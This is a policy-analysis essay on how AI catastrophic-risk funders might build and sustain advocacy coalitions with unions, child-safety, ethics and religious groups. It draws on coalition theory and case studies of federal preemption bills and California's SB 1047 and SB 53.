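The framework divides politics into policy subsystems. A subsystem consists of the people who regularly try to influence one subject in one place, such as water policy in California. They include legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists. An advocacy coalition is a group of these people who share certain beliefs and coordinate their work. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible say that a subsystem usually has two to five coalitions.

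The framework sorts beliefs into three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, liberty, equality and the role of government. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely change them.
- Policy core beliefs are a group's basic positions on a whole policy field, such as whose welfare counts most, how serious the problem is, what causes it and how far government should intervene. They change slowly.
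- Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as the details of a rule or the budget of a program. New evidence can change them fairly easily.

In AI policy, a general distrust of concentrated private power would be a deep core belief. The view that AI companies should have to prove a model safe before releasing it would be a policy core belief. A preference for reporting incidents within three days instead of fifteen would be a secondary belief.

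Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith claim that people choose their allies by policy core beliefs. Deep core beliefs are too general to settle what someone wants in a given field, and secondary beliefs may not last long enough to support an alliance. Sabatier and Weible give the example of Lake Tahoe, where people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it might agree to restrict building on steep slopes, because erosion there is severe, but would still be opponents afterwards. The framework also predicts that a group will give up secondary positions before it admits a weakness in its policy core, and that the sides in a major controversy will change little for about a decade.

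Fear of opponents also holds coalitions together. Sabatier and his colleagues coined the term "devil shift" for the tendency to see opponents as less trustworthy, more evil and more powerful than they probably are. People interpret new information through what they already believe and remember defeats better than victories, so each defeat makes the other side look more formidable. *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents* (Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt, 2020) adds that people who experience a devil shift also exaggerate how far their opponents' beliefs differ from their own. They then value their allies more and avoid the other side, which gives them fewer chances to find out they were wrong.

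This helps explain why groups coordinate when they could leave the work to others and still benefit. Sabatier and Weible offer two further reasons. Groups with similar beliefs trust one another, so working together takes less effort. They can also coordinate loosely, by watching what an ally does and choosing work that complements it. Nobody had tested any of these explanations when Sabatier and Weible wrote in 2007.

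Some alliances, called coalitions of convenience, have members who share no policy beliefs and have different goals. Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, expect such coalitions to be short-lived. The alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws fits the definition well.

### The case for resources

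In 1995 the political scientist Edella Schlager objected that shared beliefs alone can't explain why groups go to the trouble of acting together. Resource dependency theory, from the study of organizations, offers another explanation. Organizations can't produce everything they need to survive, so they have to deal with whoever controls the rest. According to a passage by Weible reproduced in the blog post *Resource Dependency Theory*, this often draws organizations into unequal relationships with more influential ones, whether or not they share beliefs.

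Fenger and Klok (2001), in *Interdependency, beliefs, and coalition behavior*, combined the two explanations. They argued that researchers using the advocacy coalition framework had studied beliefs closely but had not explained how people who share those beliefs build and maintain a coalition. To explain this, they also looked at interdependence, which exists when one group's actions affect what another can do. Interdependent groups may compete for the same scarce resource, or one may help the other reach its goal, which Fenger and Klok call symbiotic interdependence.

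They also distinguish natural interdependence, where the groups' activities affect each other anyway, from artificial interdependence, where an outsider has linked the groups for its own purposes. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. Coastal residents and environmental groups in Santa Barbara had rarely dealt with each other until an oil spill in the late 1960s gave them a common opponent. Dutch fishermen and environmentalists joined forces after a storm surge, when the government proposed coastal defenses that would have harmed fish. By contrast, American legislation created partnerships on marine aquaculture, bringing together people who might not otherwise have met.

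Fenger and Klok applied their approach to the long American dispute over offshore oil and gas leasing and found that interdependence helped considerably to explain how individual groups and coalitions behaved.

If a grant requires a union and an AI safety group to work together, the link it creates between them ends when the grant does. A shared interest would still link them after that if both would gain from the same law, such as one that protects employees who report dangers.

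### Which explanation predicts alliances better

Weible studied a dispute over marine protected areas off California, where the state would restrict fishing, to test whether shared beliefs or shared resources better explain coalitions. He asked participants which organizations they sought to coordinate with. According to Sabatier and Weible, the answers clustered by policy core beliefs, which predicted coordination better than participants' perceptions of who had power.

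Another study of the same dispute found a weakness in one of the coalitions. Its recreational and commercial fishers both opposed the protected areas, but they disagreed about what was causing the problem and formed separate groups within the coalition.

Simon Matti and Annica Sandström studied the management of large carnivores in northern Sweden and also found that people coordinated with those who shared their beliefs. Access to influential people did not help explain who worked with whom. According to Wesche and colleagues, this was the only study in their review that tested access to resources and found no effect. They also count Matti and Sandström's later paper on the same question, *The Defining Elements of Advocacy Coalitions* (2013), as support for the belief explanation.

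Evidence from California's regional planning is harder to interpret. In *Ideology, power, and the structure of policy networks* (2011), Adam Henry studied the people who shape land use and transportation there. He concluded that they don't seek out powerful people across the whole network, but may do so among those who share their ideology. Wesche and colleagues cite his study both for and against the claim that shared beliefs produce coordination. Henry's conclusion suggests that beliefs limit the pool of possible allies, and that power influences whom people choose from it.

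Personal contacts mattered too. *Belief systems and social capital as drivers of policy network structure* (2011), by Henry and two colleagues, used a survey from four California regions and found that brokers, who connect the people they know with one another, link people with similar beliefs into coalitions. *Political Homophily and Collaboration in Regional Planning Networks*, by Gerber, Henry and Lubell, found that local governments were more likely to collaborate if their residents had similar party loyalties and voting habits.

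The broadest evidence comes from Wesche and colleagues, who found 742 papers on advocacy coalitions published up to June 2020 and analyzed the 45 most informative about how coalitions coordinate. Most of the studies that measured access to money, expertise or powerful people found that this access helped explain who worked together. But the studies that compared resources directly with beliefs treated resources as a secondary influence.

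That is good evidence that beliefs matter, but it is less decisive for funders. Of the 35 papers that collected their own evidence, 17 were about the United States, and most dealt with the environment or energy. Some measured resources by asking people whom they thought influential, which is different from asking who paid them. None of the tests described above compared a coalition before and after a donor stopped funding it.

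Shared beliefs also do not always predict who will work together. Swedish opponents of fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, broadly agreed with one another but worked in scattered clusters and never formed a single coalition. In American aquaculture partnerships, a field with little conflict, people with different beliefs worked together because they shared a goal. Beliefs seem to matter more when a field is contested, although they were only moderately important in the fiercely contested fracking disputes of New York, Colorado and Texas.

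Conflict didn't always keep opponents apart, either. *Cooperative interactions among friends and foes operating within collaborative governance arrangements* (2015) examined climate policy in Colorado and found that most of the people studied interacted equally with allies and opponents. But people can interact regularly with opponents without joining a coalition with them.

Political institutions also affect what holds a coalition together. Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy in nine countries, some where a bare majority can govern alone and others where parties must share power. The closer a country was to majority rule, the more its policy actors coordinated with like-minded partners and with influential ones. Ties to influential actors could weaken the preference for like-minded partners, but only up to a point. The United States is hard to place on this scale because it has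 only two main parties but a federal system that divides power.

AI policy may be too new for these findings to apply fully. Researchers usually call a policy subsystem mature once its participants have tried to influence policy for seven to ten years, and most groups lobbying on AI have done so for less time. According to Wesche and colleagues, views in new fields are still fluid, so trust and earlier contacts probably matter more than shared beliefs, and coalitions of convenience are common. That makes partners easier to find now, but some of these alliances will probably break up as the groups work out what they think.

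### What should happen when a grant ends

Combining beliefs with interdependence gives four predictions about what should remain of a paid alliance after the last payment.

| | The partners also need each other without the grant | Only the grant links the partners |
|---|---|---|
| They share policy core beliefs | They keep working together, at a level they can afford | They stay on the same side but coordinate loosely |
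| Their policy core beliefs differ | They cooperate until the need passes | They stop working together |

These predictions concern the relationship, but the work itself may shrink even when the relationship survives. Suppose two parents' groups each lose a grant that paid for a policy officer. One still believes AI models should be tested before release and signs letters supporting this, but no longer has the staff to send anyone to hearings. The other never mentions the subject again, which suggests that the grant was its only reason to take part.

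Losing money can also break up a coalition whose members agree. Wesche and colleagues report that groups short of funds tend to put their own survival first and may leave. The researchers also distinguish a coalition's principal members, who care a great deal about the issue, from its peripheral ones. A study of Danish pharmacy policy found that principal members were more likely to remain loyal, while peripheral members might join another coalition to gain influence. This may be because peripheral members share only secondary beliefs with the rest.

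An agreement about procedures often rests on secondary beliefs. It holds while everyone wants the procedure, but it can fail if a compromise forces each group to say why it wants the procedure. This is a concern for catastrophic-risk funders, because their common ground with other groups consists largely of tests, audits and incident reports.

Suppose legislators offer to require safety tests for powerful models if the bill also shields developers from lawsuits. A catastrophic-risk funder rates the tests at +9 and the shield at −2, so it supports the deal at +7. A parents' group rates the tests at +3 and the shield at −8, so it opposes the deal at −5. Even if the group valued the funder's continued support at +2, its score would still be −3. If the dispute were instead over a reporting deadline that the group rated at −1, it would support the deal at +2 without any grant. These invented scores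 illustrate why money can help resolve a secondary disagreement but fail when a deal affects the policy core.

Similar beliefs may lead groups to coordinate, and coordinating may also make their beliefs more similar, according to *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*. If so, a long grant could make a coalition of convenience more durable. But Sabatier and Weible think learning can take ten years or more and mostly changes secondary beliefs, so a grant of one to three years is unlikely to change a partner's policy core beliefs.

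The Future of Life Institute offered its stakeholder grants in 2025 for up to three years, so most should end by about 2028. Someone could then check which grantees still take positions on powerful AI, but to learn much they would need a record of what each group had said before it received the money.

### Unions

Researchers who use the Advocacy Coalition Framework distinguish material groups, which pursue economic interests, from purposive groups, which pursue a cause. Unions are partly material groups. Research on offshore oil leasing found that self-interest mattered more to material groups than to purposive ones. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, have since proposed adding "material beliefs" to the framework to explain how self-interested groups deal with partners who have broader social goals.

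Sabatier and Weible also list the hypothesis that leaders of purposive groups are less free to choose their positions than leaders of material groups. If so, a union could accept a compromise that benefited its members when a group founded to prevent extinction could not. A union could also leave the coalition more easily if its members stood to lose, as the Laborers' union did when it quit the BlueGreen Alliance over the Keystone XL pipeline.

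A union's reliability as an ally therefore depends on its members' jobs. Construction unions gain work from data centers, so an alliance with them would probably break if safety groups demanded a halt to training larger models. Nurses and teachers have less to lose from a halt, and they share with many safety advocates the policy core belief that people should stay in charge of important decisions. A union of AI company employees would have the strongest natural link to safety groups, because its members could use whistleblower protection themselves.

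Large unions can also pay for their own staff, so if the teachers' federation stopped working on powerful AI after a grant ended, lack of money would not be a convincing explanation.

### Child-safety groups

Child-safety groups probably share more policy core beliefs with catastrophic-risk funders than the other groups do, because both want tests before release and liability for harm. They often face the same companies, and the same incident-reporting law could reveal both a chatbot's effect on a teenager and a model's help in planning an attack, so they would have interests in common even without grants.

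The main difference between the groups is whose welfare they put first, which is also a policy core belief. Many child-safety groups would reject a deal that gave up injured families' right to sue, or the state chatbot laws that a preemption bill might override, in return for tests for pandemic risks. But the alliance should survive disagreements over which tests to require or how quickly to publish the results.

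Many of these groups are small, so when a grant ends they are more likely to stop working on AI policy than to change sides. A funder could restart the work later at modest cost, as long as the people who understand AI policy are still there.

### AI ethics groups

AI ethics groups agree with safety advocates about audits, transparency and the power of large companies. They disagree about which harms are most serious and what causes them. Sabatier and Weible place both questions in the policy core, so a joint project on audits will probably last only while each side needs it.

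These groups also need a catastrophic-risk funder's money less, because the foundations in Humanity AI already pay for work close to the groups' concerns. If a group can pay for its own audit research, a funder has to offer something other than money, such as technical staff who can test the most advanced models.

The devil shift is a particular danger here, because some ethics advocates already resent the attention catastrophic scenarios attract. Each side may overestimate the other's influence and the distance between them. Schlager recommended regular meetings to build trust among unlike members, although Wesche and colleagues found little evidence on whether her advice works. Proposals for a shared ethics and safety agenda would give the two sides a reason to meet. A bill that covered only the few most powerful models would test the relationship.

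### Religious conservatives

Religious conservatives may differ from many AI safety donors on abortion, sexuality and the family. According to the framework, these deep core differences need not prevent an alliance on AI. Sabatier and Weible note that conservatives who generally prefer markets sometimes support strong rules against water pollution because they see that the market has failed there. A church network could likewise favor strict rules on AI because it thinks machines threaten human dignity. But Gerber, Henry and Lubell's finding on local governments suggests that political differences can make cooperation less likely.

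The makeup of Congress gives the two sides a reason to work together even without a grant. A standalone AI bill needs some Republican votes to pass the Senate, and safety groups have few other partners who can win those votes. Safety groups would need these partners less if Democrats won more seats or if Republicans came to support AI rules on their own.

Conservative family groups also have their own money. The Alliance for a Better Future planned a budget many times larger than the grant one of its members received from the Future of Life Institute, so the alliance's campaign for tougher AI rules will probably continue after that grant ends.

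The alliance could split over the size of government. Some religious conservatives who want to restrict chatbots would oppose a powerful new federal regulator, and many would oppose one with a mandate to police discrimination, which ethics groups might demand in return for their support. Party loyalty could also split the alliance. Sabatier and Weible cite a study of Swedish nuclear policy in which politicians gave up some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. If President Trump made opposition to AI regulation a test of loyalty, some conservative groups might do the same, however much a safety funder paid them.

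## How partners' demands change the program

Partners want something in return for their support, and their demands can dilute a catastrophic-risk funder's program in three ways. Partners may add provisions to a bill until it becomes hard to pass or carry out. They may veto a compromise that the funder would have accepted. They may also take up staff time and campaign money that the funder would have spent on catastrophic risk. A partner may do one of these without the others. For example, a union may ask for no provisions in a bill on pathogen tests but still refuse to let it override state laws.

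### The everything-bagel critique

In April 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein published *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*. He complained that American liberals keep adding worthy goals to public projects, like toppings on a bagel, until the projects become too slow or expensive to succeed. The everything-bagel critique is the argument that a policy fails at its main goal when it takes on the goals of every partner.

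One of Klein's examples was Tahanan, a San Francisco building with 145 small apartments for people who had been homeless for a long time. Private donors paid for it up front, so the developers avoided several rules that come with public money, including one that reserves part of the work for small local contractors. They finished in about three years at less than $400,000 per apartment. Similar publicly funded projects took about twice as long and cost far more.

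Klein's other main example was the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories in the United States. When the Commerce Department invited applications in February 2023, it asked companies how they would recruit women and disadvantaged people for construction jobs, protect the environment and invest in local communities. Companies that wanted more than $150 million also had to explain how they would provide child care for their workers. Klein sympathized with most of these aims, but he doubted that the program could take on so many extra goals when chips already cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan.

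Extra provisions can also slow a bill's passage. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, combined safety rules for powerful models with teacher training, workforce programs and research funding. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up to send each part to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its parts in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

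The two legislators chose that breadth themselves, so the draft doesn't show that allied groups overloaded it. It does show a possible remedy, putting a partner's demand in a separate bill, but a union with its own workforce bill has less reason to fight for the safety bill.

### Replies to Klein

Defenders reply that such conditions win votes. This is a good defense of the wage bonuses in the Inflation Reduction Act, because unions campaigned for the law that included them. It is a weaker defense of the child-care condition for chip factories. The Commerce Department added that condition after Congress had voted, so it can't have won votes for the original law, although it may please a constituency that will defend the program later. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the New York Times that the administration could use the programs Congress had passed to do some of what Congress had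 refused to do.

Another reply is that the conditions serve worthwhile goals, including the program's main one. Raimondo argued that chip companies could not find enough workers unless they hired more women, and that many women could not take the jobs without child care. In *A Liberalism That Builds Power* (The American Prospect, 2023), David Dayen made the broader argument that public investment should strengthen workers and communities, whose support helps the investment continue.

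Defenders also say the conditions cost little. If a company building a $20 billion factory pays for 1,000 child-care places at $20,000 a year each, it spends $20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the factory's cost. But Klein worries mainly about the combined effect of many conditions and the time that companies and officials spend on them. A small supplier seeking $5 million might find the paperwork much harder to handle than Intel would.

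### Whether the conditions delayed the factories

Klein's critics and supporters can both cite the program's record. Commerce announced its first large preliminary award, $1.5 billion for GlobalFoundries, in February 2024, about 18 months after the law passed. It completed most of the big awards between November 2024 and January 2025. The conditions may have slowed the negotiations, but the department also had to set up a new office, examine companies' finances and negotiate limits on their business in China.

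The delays at the largest factories seem to have had other causes. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021, before the law existed. In 2023 it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying it lacked skilled workers to install the equipment. The plant was making chips in volume by about the end of 2024, weeks after TSMC's final award. Intel postponed its Ohio factories to 2030 or later while facing financial trouble and weak demand.

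Environmental review fits Klein's argument better. Companies feared that subsidized factories would have to wait for long federal reviews, and in October 2024 Congress exempted many of the factories. The review requirement came from an older environmental law, not from demands by partners in the CHIPS coalition.

The record doesn't show how much sooner the awards would have come without the conditions. It offers only weak evidence that the conditions delayed construction, since companies started building before they received their money. Companies that found the terms too burdensome may never have applied, so the record isn't evidence that the conditions were harmless.

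### The arithmetic of vetoes

A partner that adds nothing to a bill can still stop its allies from accepting a deal. Suppose a coalition of five partners supports a compromise only if all of them agree, and each partner independently accepts a given compromise with probability 0.8. The chance that all five accept is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the coalition rejects about two out of three compromises. With ten partners, it would accept only about one in nine.

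How often the coalition accepts a deal depends heavily on how many partners must approve it and how much they have in common. If four of the five are enough, the coalition accepts about 74 percent of the time. If the partners always decide alike, it accepts 80 percent of the time. But a broad coalition is useful because its members differ, so the partners that persuade the most legislators may also be the least likely to agree on a deal.

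Sponsors can also propose another draft if the first is rejected. If a coalition has a 33 percent chance of accepting each draft, independently of the others, it has about a 70 percent chance of accepting at least one of three. Redrafting helps when partners object to details, but a partner that objects on principle will reject every draft, which makes agreement impossible under a unanimity rule.

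A partner's veto hurts a catastrophic-risk funder only if the funder would have accepted the deal and the deal could have become law. Neither was clear for the Great American AI Act.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft. It would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that make the most powerful models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), they would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A licensed outside auditor would have checked their compliance twice a year. They would have had 15 days to report serious incidents and 24 hours to report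 imminent dangers, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

In exchange, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still have regulated how people use AI.

Safety groups rejected the draft at once. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor that states had set into a federal ceiling. In the group's announcement, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie lists the state laws the group thought were at stake, which protect artists, civil rights and children online. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had already done far more on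 child safety and consumer protection.

Their allies opposed preemption at least as firmly. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized a letter from more than 130 groups, including the service employees' union and the Consumer Federation of America, asking congressional leaders to reject the bill (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said, "We oppose preemption of state authority to regulate the development and implementation of AI." In that statement, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, she named no federal protections that would change her mind.

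Software and information technology trade associations supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). But the Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

### Whether the alliances ruled out the deal

Leicht liked the draft and blames its reception on two choices by the safety groups. They decided that time was on their side and that defeating an early deal would get them a better law. They had also tied themselves to their allies from the 2025 moratorium fight, who would not trade away state laws. He worries that safety's champions will come to act "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

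Some of the timing supports Leicht. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners had spent the previous month collecting thousands of petitions in Massachusetts against preemption, and the group started its advertisements there days before Trahan published the bill. It had evidently decided to oppose any bill with preemption, whatever safety rules came with it. Leicht adds that the advertisements did not mention the safety rules and that one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

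But a researcher mainly concerned with catastrophic risk also opposed the draft on the merits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He valued its rulemaking power most. California's law lets a company comply with vague documents, and he cites xAI's brief safety framework as an example. Illinois requires outside audits, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, who may compete by being lenient. Federal officials could set minimum standards for both the documents and the audits.

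Bullock still judged the draft worse than no law because its preemption was too broad. Courts look at what a state law does, as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A court might also strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worried even more about the laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI would be more dangerous and stricter rules would be politically easier.

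That safety argument against the deal would hold even if no union or parents' group had joined the coalition. Bullock also thought it made no political sense to override child-safety laws that have powerful supporters in order to pass a bill that offered those supporters nothing.

He predicted that most safety groups, and many child-safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral if it overrode only the state laws it replaced. A partial test of that prediction soon followed.

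### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. State laws that protect minors, apply to everyone or govern how companies use AI would survive. Unlike the draft, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

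Several critics changed their position. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a release copied by Capitol Releases. Encode, which had helped collect the Massachusetts petitions, and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future both called the bill a step in the right direction. Their statements appear in *What They're Saying*, a selection of praise from Lori Trahan's office that leaves out the critics. Bullock told her office it was the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, and Leicht said it was "actually worth going for".

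Encode's change of position is the best evidence against a strict version of Leicht's claim. Allying with other opponents of preemption did not stop Encode from welcoming a narrower form seven weeks later. The AFL-CIO's statement would rule out that form too, so a coalition that needed the federation's consent still could not have accepted the bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation remained dissatisfied. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start immediately, while the new market for auditors would take years to develop. The draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the bill's would be permanent. Companies would also decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks, unless the government intervened. A group working only on catastrophic risk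 could make most of these objections.

The bill has moved even closer to what its critics want since the November elections. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal officials could order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, and developers would face new disclosure and audit rules on AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

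As of 1 December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not passed either chamber. It will expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The safety groups' refusal therefore seems to have helped improve the text, but it has not produced a law. Leicht concedes that the June draft "was never going to pass anyway". If he is right, its defeat did little direct harm. He is more concerned that other politicians will see how the groups treated Trahan and decide not to propose compromises. Trahan has kept working on the bill, which is one case against that fear, but it doesn't show whether other legislators were deterred from coming forward.

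Industry wanted preemption in exchange for accepting audits and incident reports. If stronger state laws survive, companies get much less from the bargain and Republicans have less reason to vote for it. The bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, even with Democrats running both chambers. If the new version is worth twice as much to a catastrophic-risk funder as the July bill, holding out for it makes sense only if its chance of passing is more than half the July bill's. The funder should want better odds than that if a year's delay is dangerous.

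### Staff time and campaign money

The fight over preemption also took people and money. Americans for Responsible Innovation paid for advertisements that warned about harm to children, and its partners gathered signatures. Whether that work was a diversion depends on how useful the state laws are. If Bullock is right that future state laws will be an important protection against catastrophic risk, the campaign served a safety funder's goals. But viewers of the advertisements would have learned little about that risk, so the campaign did less to build support for the next safety bill.

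The staff time an alliance takes up day to day is easier to estimate. Suppose a safety group has four policy staff working 40 hours a week each, and each of five partners asks for eight hours of help a week with letters, hearings and briefings. The partners take 40 of the group's 160 hours, or one full-time employee. The exchange is worth it if the partners' help does more for the group's bills than that employee would. Losing the same 40 hours does much more harm in the week before a committee vote, when the group can't replace the people who know the bill.

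A funder can limit this cost by paying for one coordinator shared by all the partners, but it can't easily limit the time its own grantmakers spend in the same way.

### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced two California safety bills that can be compared. Both had sponsors whose interests went beyond catastrophic risk. In California, a sponsor is an organization that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it.

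| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Encode |
| Main safety rules | Safety plans, ability to shut down a model, outside audits, legal liability for catastrophic harm | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports |
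| Provisions with wider appeal | Public computing cluster, whistleblower protection | Public computing cluster, whistleblower protection |
| Main cuts before passage | New state agency, criminal penalties, some power to sue before harm occurs | Outside audits |
| Result | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project work on catastrophic risk. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power, and Encode began as a youth movement concerned with many harms from AI. The public computing cluster, CalCompute, would give researchers and start-ups access to expensive hardware. It fits the aims of Economic Security California Action more closely than those of the safety groups, and is the clearest example of an extra provision.

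CalCompute does not seem to have weakened the safety rules in SB 1047. Developers and their supporters sought most of the cuts. In August 2024 Wiener accepted several amendments that Anthropic had requested. For example, he dropped the proposed agency and required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, a familiar legal standard, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from California still opposed the bill.

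Newsom said in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a company used AI in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. AI ethics groups often make a similar criticism of laws on frontier models. Taken literally, his message suggests that the bill addressed too few of the partners' concerns. But its narrow scope probably mattered less to him than the liability rules and the industry's opposition, because the next year he signed SB 53, which also covers only the most powerful models.

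SB 53 began with the provisions that had wider appeal and gained its safety rules later, the opposite of the order the everything-bagel critique would predict. When Wiener announced the bill's contents in February 2025, it contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. He added the catastrophic-risk rules in July, after an expert group appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency. The earlier provisions therefore kept a bill moving until the safety rules were ready. CalCompute also cost nothing at first, because it takes effect only if legislators fund it.

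The July version of the bill required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September, shortly before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. The removal mattered because an outside auditor could have challenged the kind of document at issue in Bullock's complaint about xAI.

Partners therefore did little to dilute either bill, and the companies that the bills would regulate did much more. But the two bills don't show how much an alliance with large membership groups would change a bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, but neither bill had a union, parents' group or church among its sponsors. A sponsor with a million members would probably have made larger demands than a computing cluster.

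SB 53 also shaped later laws. According to Bullock, the Great American AI Act copies some of its transparency rules almost word for word. Illinois has restored the audits that California dropped and will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

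## How AI ethics donors and catastrophic-risk donors could coordinate

The sponsors of California's SB 53 campaigned for it together without agreeing on which of AI's dangers matters most. AI ethics donors and catastrophic-risk donors have cooperated less. The foundations concerned about discrimination, jobs and democracy have formed an alliance that includes no catastrophic-risk funder.

### Humanity AI

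Ten foundations launched the Humanity AI alliance in October 2025: Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. The examples of security in the MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are very different from catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics.

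The foundations spend the money in two ways. Each makes "aligned" grants from its own budget, and together they pay into a pooled fund held by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors.

The pool made its first grants, worth $8 million, in May 2026. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organizations received $500,000 each. They include the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, which works with community researchers, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil liberties online, and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the large AI companies. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, which will hold discussions in public libraries about how communities can influence AI.

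In September the alliance opened applications for another $10 million. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, paid upfront where feasible. A group that wants to hire an organizer would find those terms easier than the Future of Life Institute's, which commit money one year at a time. But the call covers only education, labor and the arts, and it excludes research-only projects.

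MacArthur's own aligned grants are closer to the interests of catastrophic-risk funders. Its first $10 million included $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million for New America to run an international dialogue on shared AI challenges, according to the foundation.

The founders said at the launch that they would welcome more funders. Humanity AI (2026) still listed the same ten partners that September, which did not include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Future of Life Institute. The closest link is indirect, through the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, on which Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute both sit.

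Some general foundations are moving toward catastrophic risk on their own. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026), which is not part of Humanity AI, announced $100 million over five years to reduce security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It wants to act on biotechnology while safeguards are still feasible, which is close to what biosecurity donors want. It says it will concentrate on near-term problems, though.

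Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than ten times that to its AI work in 2026. Any partnership would therefore be lopsided, even counting what Humanity AI's ten foundations spend on AI outside the alliance.

### The dispute over attention

In 2016, Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the New York Times that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as racial bias in the software that courts use. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made the same complaint, calling fearmongering about existential risks unconstructive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

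The complaint usually includes a claim that talk of extinction helps the companies causing present harms, because it makes AI look immensely powerful and attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of this argument. ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with bias. The paper also cites agreements through which OpenAI restricted discussion of every kind of harm. A company using extinction to distract from present harms would have had no need to restrict talk of extinction too.

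Catastrophic-risk donors have the opposite complaint, that present harms draw attention away from the larger danger. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces this view to an ethical principle. If every life counts equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than people alive today. The risk that an AI system might end or redirect civilization then outweighs nearly everything else, even if the probability is small. Baum finds it ironic that the belief in equality that makes people object to racial bias also leads some of the long-term camp to neglect that bias.

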